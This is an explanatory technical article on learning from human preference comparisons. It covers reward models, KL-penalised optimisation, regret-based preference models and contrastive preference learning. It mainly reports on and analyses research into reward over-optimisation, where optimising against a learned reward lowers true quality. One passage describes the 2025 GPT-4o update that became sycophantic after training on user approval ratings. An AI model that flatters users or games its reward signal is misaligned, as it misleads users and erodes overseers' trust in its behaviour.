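# Contrastive preference losses and contrastive rewards in learning from human feedback

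## How a system learns from pairwise choices

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of what those systems do. It suits goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as tact in an email or smoothness in a robot's movements. Researchers first used it mostly on control problems, in which a program steers a machine or a simulated body, and it became widely known when OpenAI released ChatGPT. For language models, it is now one part of post-training, which refines a model after it has learned to predict text (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). The other main parts are fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check.

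The feedback is usually a choice between two options, because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give this as a main reason for the method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Two proposals use a contrast to change the standard recipe. Contrastive preference learning (CPL) trains the system directly on the choices, and contrastive rewards correct the scores that the standard recipe produces. Understanding either proposal requires knowing the standard recipe, so that comes first.

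The running example comes from *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026). A student asks a chatbot how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. One answer suggests an apology, a reasonable explanation and a new date. The other tells the student to say they were busy, since professors have to put up with it. A human annotator picks the polite answer. The prompt x, the preferred answer y_w (w for "wins") and the rejected answer y_l (l for "loses") form one preference pair.

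### States, actions and policies

Reinforcement learning takes its vocabulary from control problems. A state is the situation the system faces at some moment. For a robot arm, it might be the positions of the arm's joints and of the objects on the table. An action is what the system does in that state, such as sending a motor command. A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. A segment is a short sequence of states and actions, s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, …, s_k, a_k. In control problems, people compare segments, often as short video clips.

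A reward is a number attached to a single action in a single state. The value function V(s) gives the total future reward that a policy can expect from state s, usually with later rewards counting for a little less. Q(s,a) is the same total if the system takes action a in that state and then follows the policy. The difference, Q(s,a) − V(s), is the advantage of the action. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 when it grasps a cup and 0 at every other moment. When its hand is just above the cup, the robot has not yet received any reward, but the state has a high value.

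Most work on RLHF fits language models into this scheme by treating the prompt as the state and the whole answer as one action, which earns one reward. A finer description treats each token (a word or a piece of one) as an action. The state is then the prompt plus everything written so far, and the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The one-step version is simpler to optimise, but Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) object in *Contrastive Preference Learning* that real conversations run over many turns.

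### From choices to scores

The standard recipe turns choices into scores by training a reward model. Engineers usually take a pretrained language model, remove its output layer and put in its place a layer that returns a single number, r(x,y), for an answer y to a prompt x. What links these numbers to human choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

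The logistic function σ converts any difference between two scores into a probability between 0 and 1, with equal scores giving one half. Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that the annotator perceives each answer's true score plus some random error, and picks the answer with the larger total. If the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the logistic formula follows exactly. The model therefore implies that people will be inconsistent, and more so when two answers have similar scores.

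Training then adjusts the reward model until the observed choices become as probable as possible. For each pair the loss is

−log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)),

and the trainer minimises its average over the dataset. Say the reward model currently gives the polite answer 2 and the rude one 1. The difference is 1, the predicted preference probability is σ(1) = 0.73, and the loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31. Had the annotator picked the rude answer, the probability of that choice would have been 0.27 and the loss 1.31. The pull on the scores differs as well: it equals one minus the probability given to the actual choice, so the surprising label moves the gap almost three times as hard as the expected one.

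Adding 100 to both scores gives the polite answer 102 and the rude one 101, so the difference is still 1 and the loss is still 0.31. The same holds for any constant, and the constant may differ from prompt to prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states the general result that two reward functions predict identical preferences if they differ only by some function f(x) of the prompt. Pairs therefore determine only the differences between scores for answers to the same prompt. They can show that the polite email is better than the rude one by a certain margin, but not that it is good, or that an email scoring 2 is worse than an answer scoring 5 to a question about tax. A trained network does set an overall level for the scores on each prompt, but the labels don't determine that level.

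Practitioners deal with this by convention. They can fix the score of a reference answer, which makes the best-fitting reward unique, or shift the scores so that they average zero.

### From scores to a policy

In the second stage the reward model stands in for the annotator, and training looks for a policy whose answers score well. Maximising the score alone would be reckless, since the reward model has seen only a limited range of answers. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, normally the model as it stood before preference training:

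maximise E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here E is the average over prompts and the policy's own answers. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over those answers. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they diverge. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. The penalty keeps the policy near the answers on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto one high-scoring answer.

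This problem has an exact solution. For a given prompt the optimal policy is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, substitute the formula back into the objective, which becomes β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is at its best, zero, only when π equals π*.

In the example, suppose the reference policy gives only the two answers, each half the time. With β = 1, the scores of 2 and 1 raise the polite answer's probability to 73 per cent. With β = 0.2 it rises to 99.3 per cent, and with β = 5 to only 55 per cent. Adding 100 to both scores again changes nothing, because the factor exp(100/β) appears in both the numerator and Z(x) and cancels. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that adding a per-prompt constant changes neither the predicted preferences nor the optimal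 policy.

The formula is exact, but nobody can use it directly because Z(x) sums over every possible answer. The language model Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, which allows some 10^102 different answers of twenty tokens. Training approximates the optimum instead, most often with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). In each round, the current policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm subtracts the KL penalty. Another network, the critic, estimates the value at each token, and the algorithm uses these estimates to calculate whether a token led to more or less reward than expected. The update makes the better tokens more likely and the worse ones less likely. PPO also clips the ratio of new to old probabilities to discourage large changes in a single round. The critic takes up memory, and some newer algorithms drop it, such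 as Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt.

### Noisy and thin data

The second stage depends entirely on the labels, and people do not label consistently. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a check in which people relabelled verified pairs without help from language models and matched the original human labels only 76 to 81 per cent of the time. Estimates of noise in public datasets vary widely. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the share of noisy labels at 39 per cent in HH-RLHF, a widely used collection of conversations with AI assistants. For two other human-labelled sets, it gives 48 per cent in SHP and below 4 per cent in HelpSteer. A rate of 48 per cent would make labels barely better than coin tosses, so these figures probably include honest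 disagreement as well as mistakes.

The Bradley–Terry model predicts frequent disagreement. When two answers' scores differ by 1, as in the example, 27 per cent of choices go to the lower-scoring answer. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) drew 300,000 simulated labels from the model, and 33.6 per cent differed from those a noiseless judge would have given. This noise averages out over enough data, but differences between annotators in expertise or values may not, because a single reward model blends them into one score that may suit no group. Pairwise labels also lose information, since a pair on which people would split 51 to 49 can get the same label as one on which they would split 99 to 1.

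Having too little data is a separate problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that reward models of every size tested did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Beyond that, more data helps, but slowly. Aouad and colleagues used a large reward model in place of the human judge, trained much smaller ones on between 600 and 300,000 of its choices, and measured the best true score they could reach by selecting with the small models. The gain grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, a quantity that rises by only 40 per cent over that five-hundredfold range. A plain logarithm fitted nearly as well, and slightly better in some noisy runs, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that gains grow slowly.

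### Over-optimisation

An imperfect reward model can still guide training for a while. Over-optimisation begins when further training raises the reward model's score while true quality falls. Gao and colleagues measured this effect using a reward model of 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. It labelled 100,000 pairs, and smaller reward models learned from those labels. When the researchers optimised against the smaller models, the gold score rose at first and later declined.

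For best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the gold score followed the curve d(a − b·d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and a and b are fitted constants. The curve peaks at d = a/2b and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. The researchers chose this form using runs with n up to 1,000, and it then held up to n = 60,000, which is a better test than a curve fitted to all the data afterwards. The judge was a model, so the experiment shows how a weak reward model diverges from a strong one, and the size of the effect could differ with human judges.

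If the small model's score were the true score plus independent, normally distributed error, selecting for a high score would partly select for errors in an answer's favour. True quality would then rise more slowly than the score, but it would keep rising. Gao and colleagues conclude that the observed fall in quality requires either errors with a different distribution or a different kind of failure. One plausible cause is that optimisation moves the policy towards unusual answers, about which the reward model learned little from the comparisons.

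The KL penalty gave only limited protection in the same experiments. It worked like early stopping, limiting how far the policy moved from its starting point without measurably improving true quality at a given distance. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. An ordinary reward model also gives no warning of the danger. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a model returns one number with no indication of how certain that number is.

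A related failure occurred in a deployed system in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, partly using an added reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model became markedly sycophantic, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) gives the early assessment that several changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Nobody published a curve of true quality against reward score, so the case does not establish over-optimisation in the strict sense. It does show that training with a reward partly based on users' approval can produce behaviour the designers did not want.

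### Two meanings of "contrastive"

Contrastive preference losses and contrastive rewards address different parts of this process and have little in common beyond the word "contrastive". The ordinary reward-model loss already compares a preferred answer with a rejected one, but it trains the model that scores answers.

*Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) keeps the reward model and PPO but adjusts the reward by comparing each new answer with baseline answers. Before training, the reference model writes several baseline answers to each prompt. The trainer then subtracts their average score from the score of every new answer to that prompt. If a new answer scores 2 and the baseline answers average 1.2, PPO receives a reward of 0.8. This comparison needs no human labels. The method is motivated by noisy labels, and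 Shen and colleagues argue that the subtraction penalises scores about which the reward model is uncertain. That claim needs scrutiny because the average is constant for each prompt.

Hejna and colleagues' contrastive preference learning (CPL) trains the policy directly on labelled pairs, without a separate reward model or PPO. Its loss raises the probability of the preferred behaviour relative to the rejected one. The name comes from contrastive learning, in which a network learns to tell a positive example from negative ones. Removing the reward model does not by itself prevent over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that performance also rises and then falls in methods that train language models directly on pairs. CPL also models annotators differently, assuming that they compare segments by regret, meaning how far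 each falls short of the best possible behaviour, rather than by the reward collected along the way.

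## What people judge when they compare two behaviours

Every method that learns from choices needs an assumption about how people judge, as CPL does, because the training loss is derived from that assumption. If annotators judge differently, even careful and consistent labels can lead to the wrong behaviour.

### Two scores for a segment

Most research on segments puts partial return into the Bradley–Terry model. The score of a segment is then the sum of the rewards within it:

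P(segment 1 preferred to segment 2) = σ(Σ₁ r − Σ₂ r),

where Σ₁ and Σ₂ are sums over the steps of each segment. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed replacing each reward with the optimal advantage A*, the advantage of an action when the best possible policy takes over afterwards:

P(segment 1 preferred to segment 2) = σ(Σ₁ A* − Σ₂ A*) = σ(regret₂ − regret₁).

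An optimal action has an advantage of zero and any other action a negative one. Regret, the negated sum, is therefore zero for a faultless segment and positive for every other. When actions have certain outcomes, the values of the states in the middle of the segment cancel, which leaves

regret = V*(start) − [partial return + V*(end)],

with V* for the value of a state under the best policy. Partial return is one ingredient of regret. The other two are how promising the situation was at the start of the segment and how promising it was at the end.

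Suppose a robot receives −1 for every step until it reaches a goal five steps away, so the best total it can achieve is −5. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal. It collects −2 and ends three steps away, where the best remaining total is −3, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. In the other clip it takes two steps away from the goal. It also collects −2 but ends seven steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4, which counts the two wasted steps and the two needed to undo them. Partial return is −2 in both clips, so the partial return model predicts that people choose each clip with probability 0.5. The regret model predicts that they choose the first clip with probability σ(4) = 0.98.

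The prediction of 0.98 depends on the scale of the rewards. If each step had a reward of −0.1, the difference in regret would be 0.4 and the prediction would be only 0.60. Knox and colleagues therefore fitted a scale for each model before comparing the models' predictions.

The two models can also predict opposite preferences. In another of Knox and colleagues' examples, one car speeds towards a brick wall that it has not yet hit, while another escapes an imminent crash with a scrape. The scrape reduces the second car's reward, but the first car has lost none so far, so the partial return model predicts that people will prefer the clip of the first car. The two models make the same prediction in the special case where both segments start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance.

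### The lottery ticket

The formula with the start and end values can give wrong results when outcomes depend on chance. A lottery ticket that costs 1 and pays 1,000 with a probability of one in 10,000 loses 0.9 on average, so not buying it is optimal and has a value of 0. A clip in which somebody buys the ticket and wins has a partial return of 999, so its regret under the formula is −999, which is far better than the regret of the optimal decision.

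The advantage form avoids this because it uses an action's expected result instead of the observed one. Each step contributes V*(s) − Q*(s,a), so buying the ticket contributes 0 − (−0.9) = 0.9 whether the ticket wins or loses. In the derivation by Knox and colleagues, the two forms differ at each step by r + V*(next state) − Q*(s,a), which is the part of the result due to luck.

Knox and colleagues suspect that people can either set luck aside in this way and judge decisions, or judge outcomes, and that people's training and the labelling interface influence which they do. Their human data could not settle the question because the task involved no chance, and without chance both forms give the same number.

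### What unlimited choices would reveal

Even with unlimited labels, a researcher could fail to learn what annotators want if quite different goals would have produced the same labels. Knox and colleagues define a formal test for this problem. They suppose that one preference model generates infinitely many labels for every possible pair of segments of some fixed length. The model is identifiable if the reward function that best fits these labels always has the same optimal policies as the true one, though the two functions may assign different rewards.

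The regret model passes this test. The labels order all segments by regret. The lowest possible regret is zero, and only segments made up entirely of optimal actions reach it, so the top of the ordering contains exactly those segments. They show which actions are optimal in which states, which is enough to determine an optimal policy. This argument uses only the ordering, so it holds for both noisy and perfectly consistent annotators and does not require the logistic function.

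Partial return fails in three settings, one of which is perfectly consistent labelling. Suppose a safe action always earns 0, while a risky action earns 11 or −10 with equal probability. The risky action is better because it earns 0.5 on average. If the win were worth 9, the average would be −0.5 and the safe action would be better. Labels based on partial return are the same in both cases: the winning clip beats the safe clip, which beats the losing clip. With labels based on regret, both risky clips, including the losing one, beat the safe clip when the win is worth 11, and both lose to it when the win is worth 9. Noisy labels would let partial return distinguish the two cases in this example, because how often people prefer the winning clip to the safe one depends on the size of the win. But this relies on people's errors following the logistic curve exactly.

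Partial return also fails in tasks whose length depends on what the system does. Adding 2 to every reward in the robot example makes each step earn +1. Two segments of equal length gain the same amount, so the labels stay the same, but the optimal policy is now to avoid the goal forever. Adding a constant is harmless in reward models for language because each answer counts as a single action, so the system cannot gain reward by taking more steps.

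The remaining setting is a segment with only one action. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one, and changing it often changes which policy is optimal. A one-action segment contains no later rewards, so its partial return holds no information about γ, but its regret does because V* and Q* include future rewards.

The results so far assume that people follow one model or the other. They give engineers a reason to hope that people judge by regret, but they are not evidence that people do. Knox and colleagues found the same advantage for regret with finite data in 100 randomly generated grid worlds, where each model learned from labels it had produced. In one count with 30 labels, the regret model led to near-optimal behaviour in 83 worlds and the partial-return model in 73. With 3,000 labels, the figures were 96 and 91.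 When the researchers trained each model on the other's labels, the regret model learned less than the partial-return model. A regret-based method may therefore be more fragile if people do not behave as it assumes.

### The delivery study

To find out what people do, Knox and colleagues built a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. A van earns 50 for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ends the game. The van loses 1 for each move on ordinary road and 2 for each move on brick. A coin adds 1 to a move's reward and a roadblock subtracts 1. The researchers designed the game so that bad driving is easy to spot but the best route is hard to work out, which makes it a somewhat harder test for the regret model.

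The researchers recruited 143 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Participants first learned the rules, with rewards expressed as dollars, and drove the van themselves. They then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move segments. The researchers removed 58 people who scored poorly on a comprehension test and another 35 who had ever preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. That left 50 people and 1,812 preferences.

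The measure of fit was the average loss on held-out labels, where lower is better and guessing gives 0.69. The partial return model scored 0.62 and the regret model 0.57. This means that the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the observed choices was 54 per cent for partial return and 56 per cent for regret, against 50 per cent for guessing. Ties count as half a choice each way, which lowers both models' figures. Regret therefore describes these people's choices better, but it leaves much of their behaviour unexplained.

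The researchers also fitted a more flexible model, with separate weights for the value of the start state, the partial return and the value of the end state. Partial return corresponds to weights of 0, 1 and 0, and regret to −1, 1 and 1. The fitted weights, scaled so that the largest was 1, were −0.53, 1 and 0.94, and the loss fell to 0.548. People cared about where the van ended up almost as much as about the money it made on the way, but they allowed for its starting position only about half as much as the regret model prescribes.

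The behaviour that results from the labels matters most in the end. Knox and colleagues divided the data into training sets of different sizes, learned a reward function from each set with each model, and computed the best policy for each reward function. With about 180 labels or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving, though the regret model usually scored slightly higher. With roughly 18 to 90 labels, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often. The difference was statistically significant at most sizes, but not at the smallest.

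The gap was much larger in the first batch of data, which contained 1,437 of the preferences. On a scale where random driving scores 0 and the best possible driving scores 1, the regret model scored 0.999 and partial return scored −12.7. The first batch had no segments that ended early, so nothing in it fixed the constant that partial return leaves undetermined. The researchers collected a second batch specifically to help partial return. When they removed only the early-ending segments from the full dataset, partial return's score fell back to −12.7. That drop came from the identifiability problem in tasks of variable length, so it doesn't measure how badly partial return describes human judgement.

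### When engineers mistake an advantage for a reward

If people judge by something close to regret, it is surprising that methods based on partial return have worked so well. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*. Both preference models sum a number for each step over the segment and pass the result through the logistic function. An engineer who fits these numbers to regret-based labels will therefore learn an estimate of the optimal advantage, even if the engineer calls it a reward. The usual next step is to run reinforcement learning with this estimate as the reward.

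With an exact advantage function, this mistake does not harm the final policy. The best action in every state scores 0 and every other action scores less, so a policy collects the maximum total of 0 only by choosing an optimal action every time. The set of optimal policies is unchanged, and the discount factor no longer matters. Learning also becomes easier, because the immediate score identifies the right move. In the robot example, a step towards the goal scores 0 and a step away scores −2. Reinforcement learning is not even needed, since the system could take the highest-scoring action in each state.

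An estimated advantage is riskier, because labels on segments of equal length do not determine its overall level. Suppose the estimates in the robot example are all too high by 2, so that a step towards the goal scores 2 and a step away scores 0. Walking straight to the goal collects 10 and ends the task, while stepping back and forth collects 2 per round trip forever. A robot trained on these scores with reinforcement learning would never reach the goal, although one that simply took the highest-scoring action would still walk there. If the estimates are too low, reinforcement learning is biased towards ending the task as soon as possible.

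Knox and colleagues tested this account in 1,080 training runs on small grid worlds, with simulated labels. The two ways of using the learned function performed differently in 75 runs, and in 73 of those, the better one was the one predicted from the best score available in a loop. A partial remedy is to include segments that continue after the task has ended, with the reward for the extra steps fixed at 0. This moved the highest score in each state closer to 0, but not all the way.

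### Are language models already trained on regret?

The short talk *Your RLHF fine-tuning is Secretly Applying a Regret Preference* (Knox, 2023) extends the argument to chatbots. Knox hypothesises that annotators give regret-based preferences and that engineers who fine-tune language models apply the regret model without knowing it.

The argument for the second part depends on the discount factor, γ. Standard training looks for the highest-scoring answer at each turn, as if the conversation ended there. If the score is a reward, this makes sense for a conversation only when γ is 0, so that nothing after the current answer counts. Engineers give no reason for assuming this. If the score is an optimal advantage, the same computation is correct for any γ, because the advantage already accounts for what follows.

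For that reason, the success of chatbots cannot show which reading is right. When an exchange ends after one answer, there is no future to consider and the two models coincide. They differ only when later turns matter. When the student needs to write to a professor, a chatbot that first asks why the assignment was late has not yet produced anything useful, but its question may lead to a better email. An annotator who prefers the question to a hasty draft is looking ahead, as the regret model predicts. Whether annotators of real conversations do so is the first part of Knox's hypothesis, and neither his talk nor the 2023 paper offers human data on it. The choice of model would matter more in practice if labels covered several turns at once. Knox points out that partial return with γ at 0 would then ignore every answer after the first.

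*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly suggests that people judge an unfinished chain of reasoning by the continuation they expect.

### Changing the annotators to fit the model

No simple formula describes people fully, so one could also try to bring people closer to the formula. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this with the delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Everyone learned the same rewards, and the researchers tried to change only how people turned what they valued into choices, not what they valued.

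In one experiment the screen displayed each segment's regret or partial return. This is impossible in practice because nobody knows the true reward, but it tests how far people's preferences can be shifted. Another experiment taught people to calculate one of the two quantities before they labelled anything. The lightest intervention changed only the wording of the question. People were asked which path they preferred in the neutral version, and which had "better immediate outcomes" or reflected "better decision-making" in the others. Two follow-ups tested whether the training carried over to a new game, with a spaceship in place of the van, and whether rewording worked when chance affected the outcome.

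| Intervention | People in each group | Shift towards partial return | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the quantity | 39 to 43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Teach the calculation | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Teach it, then switch games | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
| Reword the question | 9 | Small (p < 0.05) | Small, not significant |
| Reword it in a game with chance | 10 | Not tested | Not significant |

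The groups in all but the top row are very small. The tests also compare individual labels, and labels from one person tend to resemble each other, so the results are probably less certain than the p-values suggest.

When people's preferences conformed more closely to a preference model, the learned reward functions were usually better. Partial return was the one clear exception. People trained to use it did follow it, but the resulting policies were comparatively poor, which the researchers attribute to partial return's identifiability problems.

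Two things might explain why regret training did not carry over to the spaceship game. Calculating regret is tiring, and people in that group reported more trouble concentrating. They also had less room to improve their fit to the regret model, because the untrained control group in that game already fitted it better than people trained on partial return fitted the partial return model. The control group's result is some of the best support for the regret model since the original study, because it comes from new people and a new game.

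The questions worked less well when outcomes depended on chance. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked people which path they would prefer to start with, intending to draw attention to outcomes, including luck. The question instead shifted people's choices significantly towards regret, which disregards luck. The question about decision-making was meant to produce that shift but had no significant effect. The researchers still consider both kinds of label useful, because outcome-based choices show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, while regret-based choices show that buying the ticket was a mistake.

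### What judges believe

The regret model assumes that a person scoring a segment by A* knows, at least roughly, what the best possible behaviour would have been. Players of a small grid game know this to some extent, but someone comparing two surgical robots or two long computer programs may not. Knox and colleagues concede that the assumption holds less well for people with less expertise.

A judge may also be wrong about how the world works. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, describe a robot looking for treasure on a grid. A judge who believes that leaving by the left edge brings the robot back on the right will prefer a clip of it heading left. If the grid does not wrap around, and the learning system models this correctly, the regret model fits the choice only if the judge values the left edge for its own sake, so the system infers a goal that the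 judge does not have.

Their alternative scores a segment by its bootstrapped return, the partial return plus the judge's own estimate of the value of the end state:

score = Σ r + V(end).

The learner fits r and V together and does not require V to be correct, so V can absorb the judge's mistakes about the world without distorting r. Marklund and Van Roy prove that, under two axioms about how choices relate to long-run preferences, any r recovered in this way expresses the judge's real goals. In simulations on a grid of 25 cells, they recovered the same reward from two artificial judges, one of which was given the belief that the walls wrap around. They needed about 15,000 comparisons to reach their accuracy target, which is a lot for such a small grid.

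The proposal was made without human data, but the delivery study is relevant to it. Bootstrapped return gives the start state no weight and regret gives it full weight, while the people in that study gave it about half. The difference between the two theories disappears when both segments begin in the same state.

Judges also have beliefs about the machine. In the regret model, they imagine perfect behaviour after the clip ends. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do, by recruiting 259 people to compare videos from a driving simulator. Each of the 15 pairs showed a fast drive, which would be dangerous if the car drove imperfectly, and a slower, safer one. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw neither video. After attention checks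 and balancing, 46 people remained in each group.

Participants who had seen the crash favoured the safer drives more than those who had seen good driving did (p = 0.015). The effect was small, neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video, and the analysis used only answers given with extremely high confidence. A crash might also make people cautious about driving in general, but participants who had seen it wrote more critical comments about this particular car's skills, as rated by GPT-4.

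If the effect is real, it counts against both models, because every group saw the same comparison videos, so neither the rewards in them nor the best possible continuation had changed. Dandekar and colleagues keep the form of the regret model but replace the optimal policy with the policy the judge believes the machine will follow. This differs from measuring regret against the behaviour policy, which produced the clips.

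They also ask what judges should believe about a machine's control over its moves, using simulated labels and CPL in a small grid world with cliffs. When the machine moved at random half the time, labels that assumed perfect control led to an average return of −8.45, compared with −7.36 for labels that assumed the true rate of random moves. With the first set of labels, the machine learned to walk too close to the edge. When it moved at random a tenth of the time, however, labels that assumed perfect control did better, with an average return of 3.11 compared with 1.47.

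There is little human evidence from outside grid worlds, and the driving study did not test which of the two original models fits better. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes a robotics experiment with five volunteers, most of whom preferred the segment with the lower total reward in comparisons like the one it illustrates, because a high-scoring movement can look clumsy. This is only weak evidence against partial return, since it comes from a chosen example and five people, and a movement that looks clumsy does not necessarily have high regret. Knox is also a co-author of the delivery study, the experiments on influencing annotators and the driving study, so the regret model still lacks a sizeable test by an independent group.

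Some researchers avoid the dispute. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) accepts the finding that partial return poorly describes people's choices between segments, and has its simulated annotators compare complete runs of a task, which leave no future for the judge to imagine. The drawback is that each label covers many more actions, so it is harder to work out which of them made one run better than the other.

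## Turning regret into a loss on the policy

If annotators judge by regret, their choices contain information about which actions work out best in the long run. A system could then learn a policy directly from those choices, without estimating a reward and running reinforcement learning on it. To do this, Hejna and colleagues used a formula from a branch of reinforcement learning that rewards randomness. The formula links an action's advantage to the probability that the best policy gives it.

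### Reading advantages off a policy

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an optimal policy can always choose the highest-valued action with certainty. Its probabilities are then 1 for that action and 0 for the rest, so they do not show whether the second-best action is nearly as good or disastrous. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning changes the objective to

maximise E[Σ γ^t (r(s_t,a_t) − α log π(a_t|s_t))].

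The average of −log π is the policy's entropy, which measures how random its choices are. The temperature α sets how much randomness is worth compared with reward. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, wanted such policies because a robot that has learned several ways of moving explores better and is easier to retrain for a new task. CPL needs only the form of the optimum:

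π*(a|s) = exp((Q*(s,a) − V*(s))/α).

Q* and V* here include future entropy as well as future reward. V*(s) equals α log Σ_a exp(Q*(s,a)/α), the value that makes the action probabilities sum to one. The formula for the policy has the same form as the KL-penalised optimum for language models, but with Q* in place of the reward and no reference policy. For example, if α = 1 and two actions have Q* values of 0 and −1, then V* is 0.31 and the policy chooses the actions with probabilities 0.73 and 0.27.

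Q* − V* is the advantage, so taking logarithms gives

A*(s,a) = α log π*(a|s).

Anyone who knows this optimal policy therefore knows the advantage of every action, and the reverse is also true.

### From advantages to a loss

With discounting, the regret model predicts that an annotator prefers one segment (w) to another (l) with probability

P = σ(Σ_w γ^t A*(s_t,a_t) − Σ_l γ^t A*(s_t,a_t)).

Hejna and colleagues replace each advantage with α log π*. The optimal policy is unknown, so they put the policy in training, π, in its place and adjust it until the observed choices become as probable as possible. For each pair the loss is

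−log σ(α Σ_w γ^t log π(a_t|s_t) − α Σ_l γ^t log π(a_t|s_t)).

This is the ordinary reward-model loss, except that a segment's score is now a weighted sum of the policy's own log-probabilities.

In an example with two segments of two steps each and no discounting, the policy gives the preferred actions probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.30, and the rejected actions 0.2 and 0.3, which multiply to 0.06. With α = 1, the predicted preference is the first product divided by the sum of the two, 0.30/(0.30 + 0.06) = 0.83, and the loss is 0.18. With α = 0.1, the difference between the summed log-probabilities shrinks from 1.61 to 0.16, so the predicted preference falls to 0.54 and the loss rises to 0.62.

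The policy is the same in both cases, but the assumed relation between its randomness and the annotator's inconsistency changes. Suppose an annotator compares two single actions in the same state and prefers one 73 per cent of the time. With α = 1, the policy that fits these labels is 2.7 times as likely to take the preferred action, which matches the annotator's odds. With α = 0.1, the same labels require a ratio of about 22,000 to one. A small α therefore makes the policy strongly favour one action even when the labels are quite inconsistent.

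Each training step pushes up the log-probability of every preferred action and pushes down that of every rejected one, with a gradient of magnitude αγ^t(1 − P). In the example with α = 1, this magnitude is 0.17 for all four actions. Both preferred actions get the same push because we can't tell from a single pair which of them made the segment better. Separating their effects requires other pairs in which one of them appears alongside different actions.

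CPL needs no reward model, critic or simulator because an advantage, unlike a reward, already includes an action's later consequences. The annotators have to judge those consequences, and CPL has no later stage that could correct their mistakes. *SP3O* (2026), which proposes another way of learning from segments without a reward model, identifies this reliance on annotators as the regret model's main assumption.

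### Why CPL does not learn the advantage itself

Earlier regret-based algorithms still used a reward function and had to re-estimate the optimal advantage every time it changed. According to Hejna and colleagues, researchers had tested them only in simple grid worlds. A more obvious approach is to train a network to output an advantage for each state and action, as one would train a reward model, and then extract a policy from it.

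The trouble is that most functions are not the optimal advantage of anything. In the maximum-entropy setting, exp(A*/α) is a probability, so in every state

Σ_a exp(A*(s,a)/α) = 1.

If a network returns 0 and −1 for the only two actions, with α = 1, their exponentials sum to 1.37 instead of one. Subtracting 0.31 from both outputs easily corrects this. For a robot arm with continuous motor commands, the sum becomes an integral over every possible command, and it must equal one in every state throughout training. Hejna and colleagues consider this intractable for large networks.

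A policy network satisfies the constraint by construction. With a finite list of actions, its last layer divides each action's weight by the sum of all the weights. With continuous actions, it can return the centre and width of a bell curve, which always has an area of one.

The constraint also fixes the overall level of the advantages, which labels on segments of equal length do not determine. Adding 2 to every advantage, as in the earlier robot example, is impossible in CPL because the probabilities would no longer sum to one.

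Labels comparing complete runs from the same starting point narrow down the scores even less. Suppose the robot starts five steps from its goal and either walks straight there or first takes one step away, which makes seven steps in all. With a reward of −1 per step, the totals are −5 and −7. With advantages of 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away, the totals are 0 and −2. The difference is 2 either way, so both sets of scores predict the same choices. But only the advantages show which way to walk, since the reward is −1 in both directions. An unconstrained network could learn either set from these labels.

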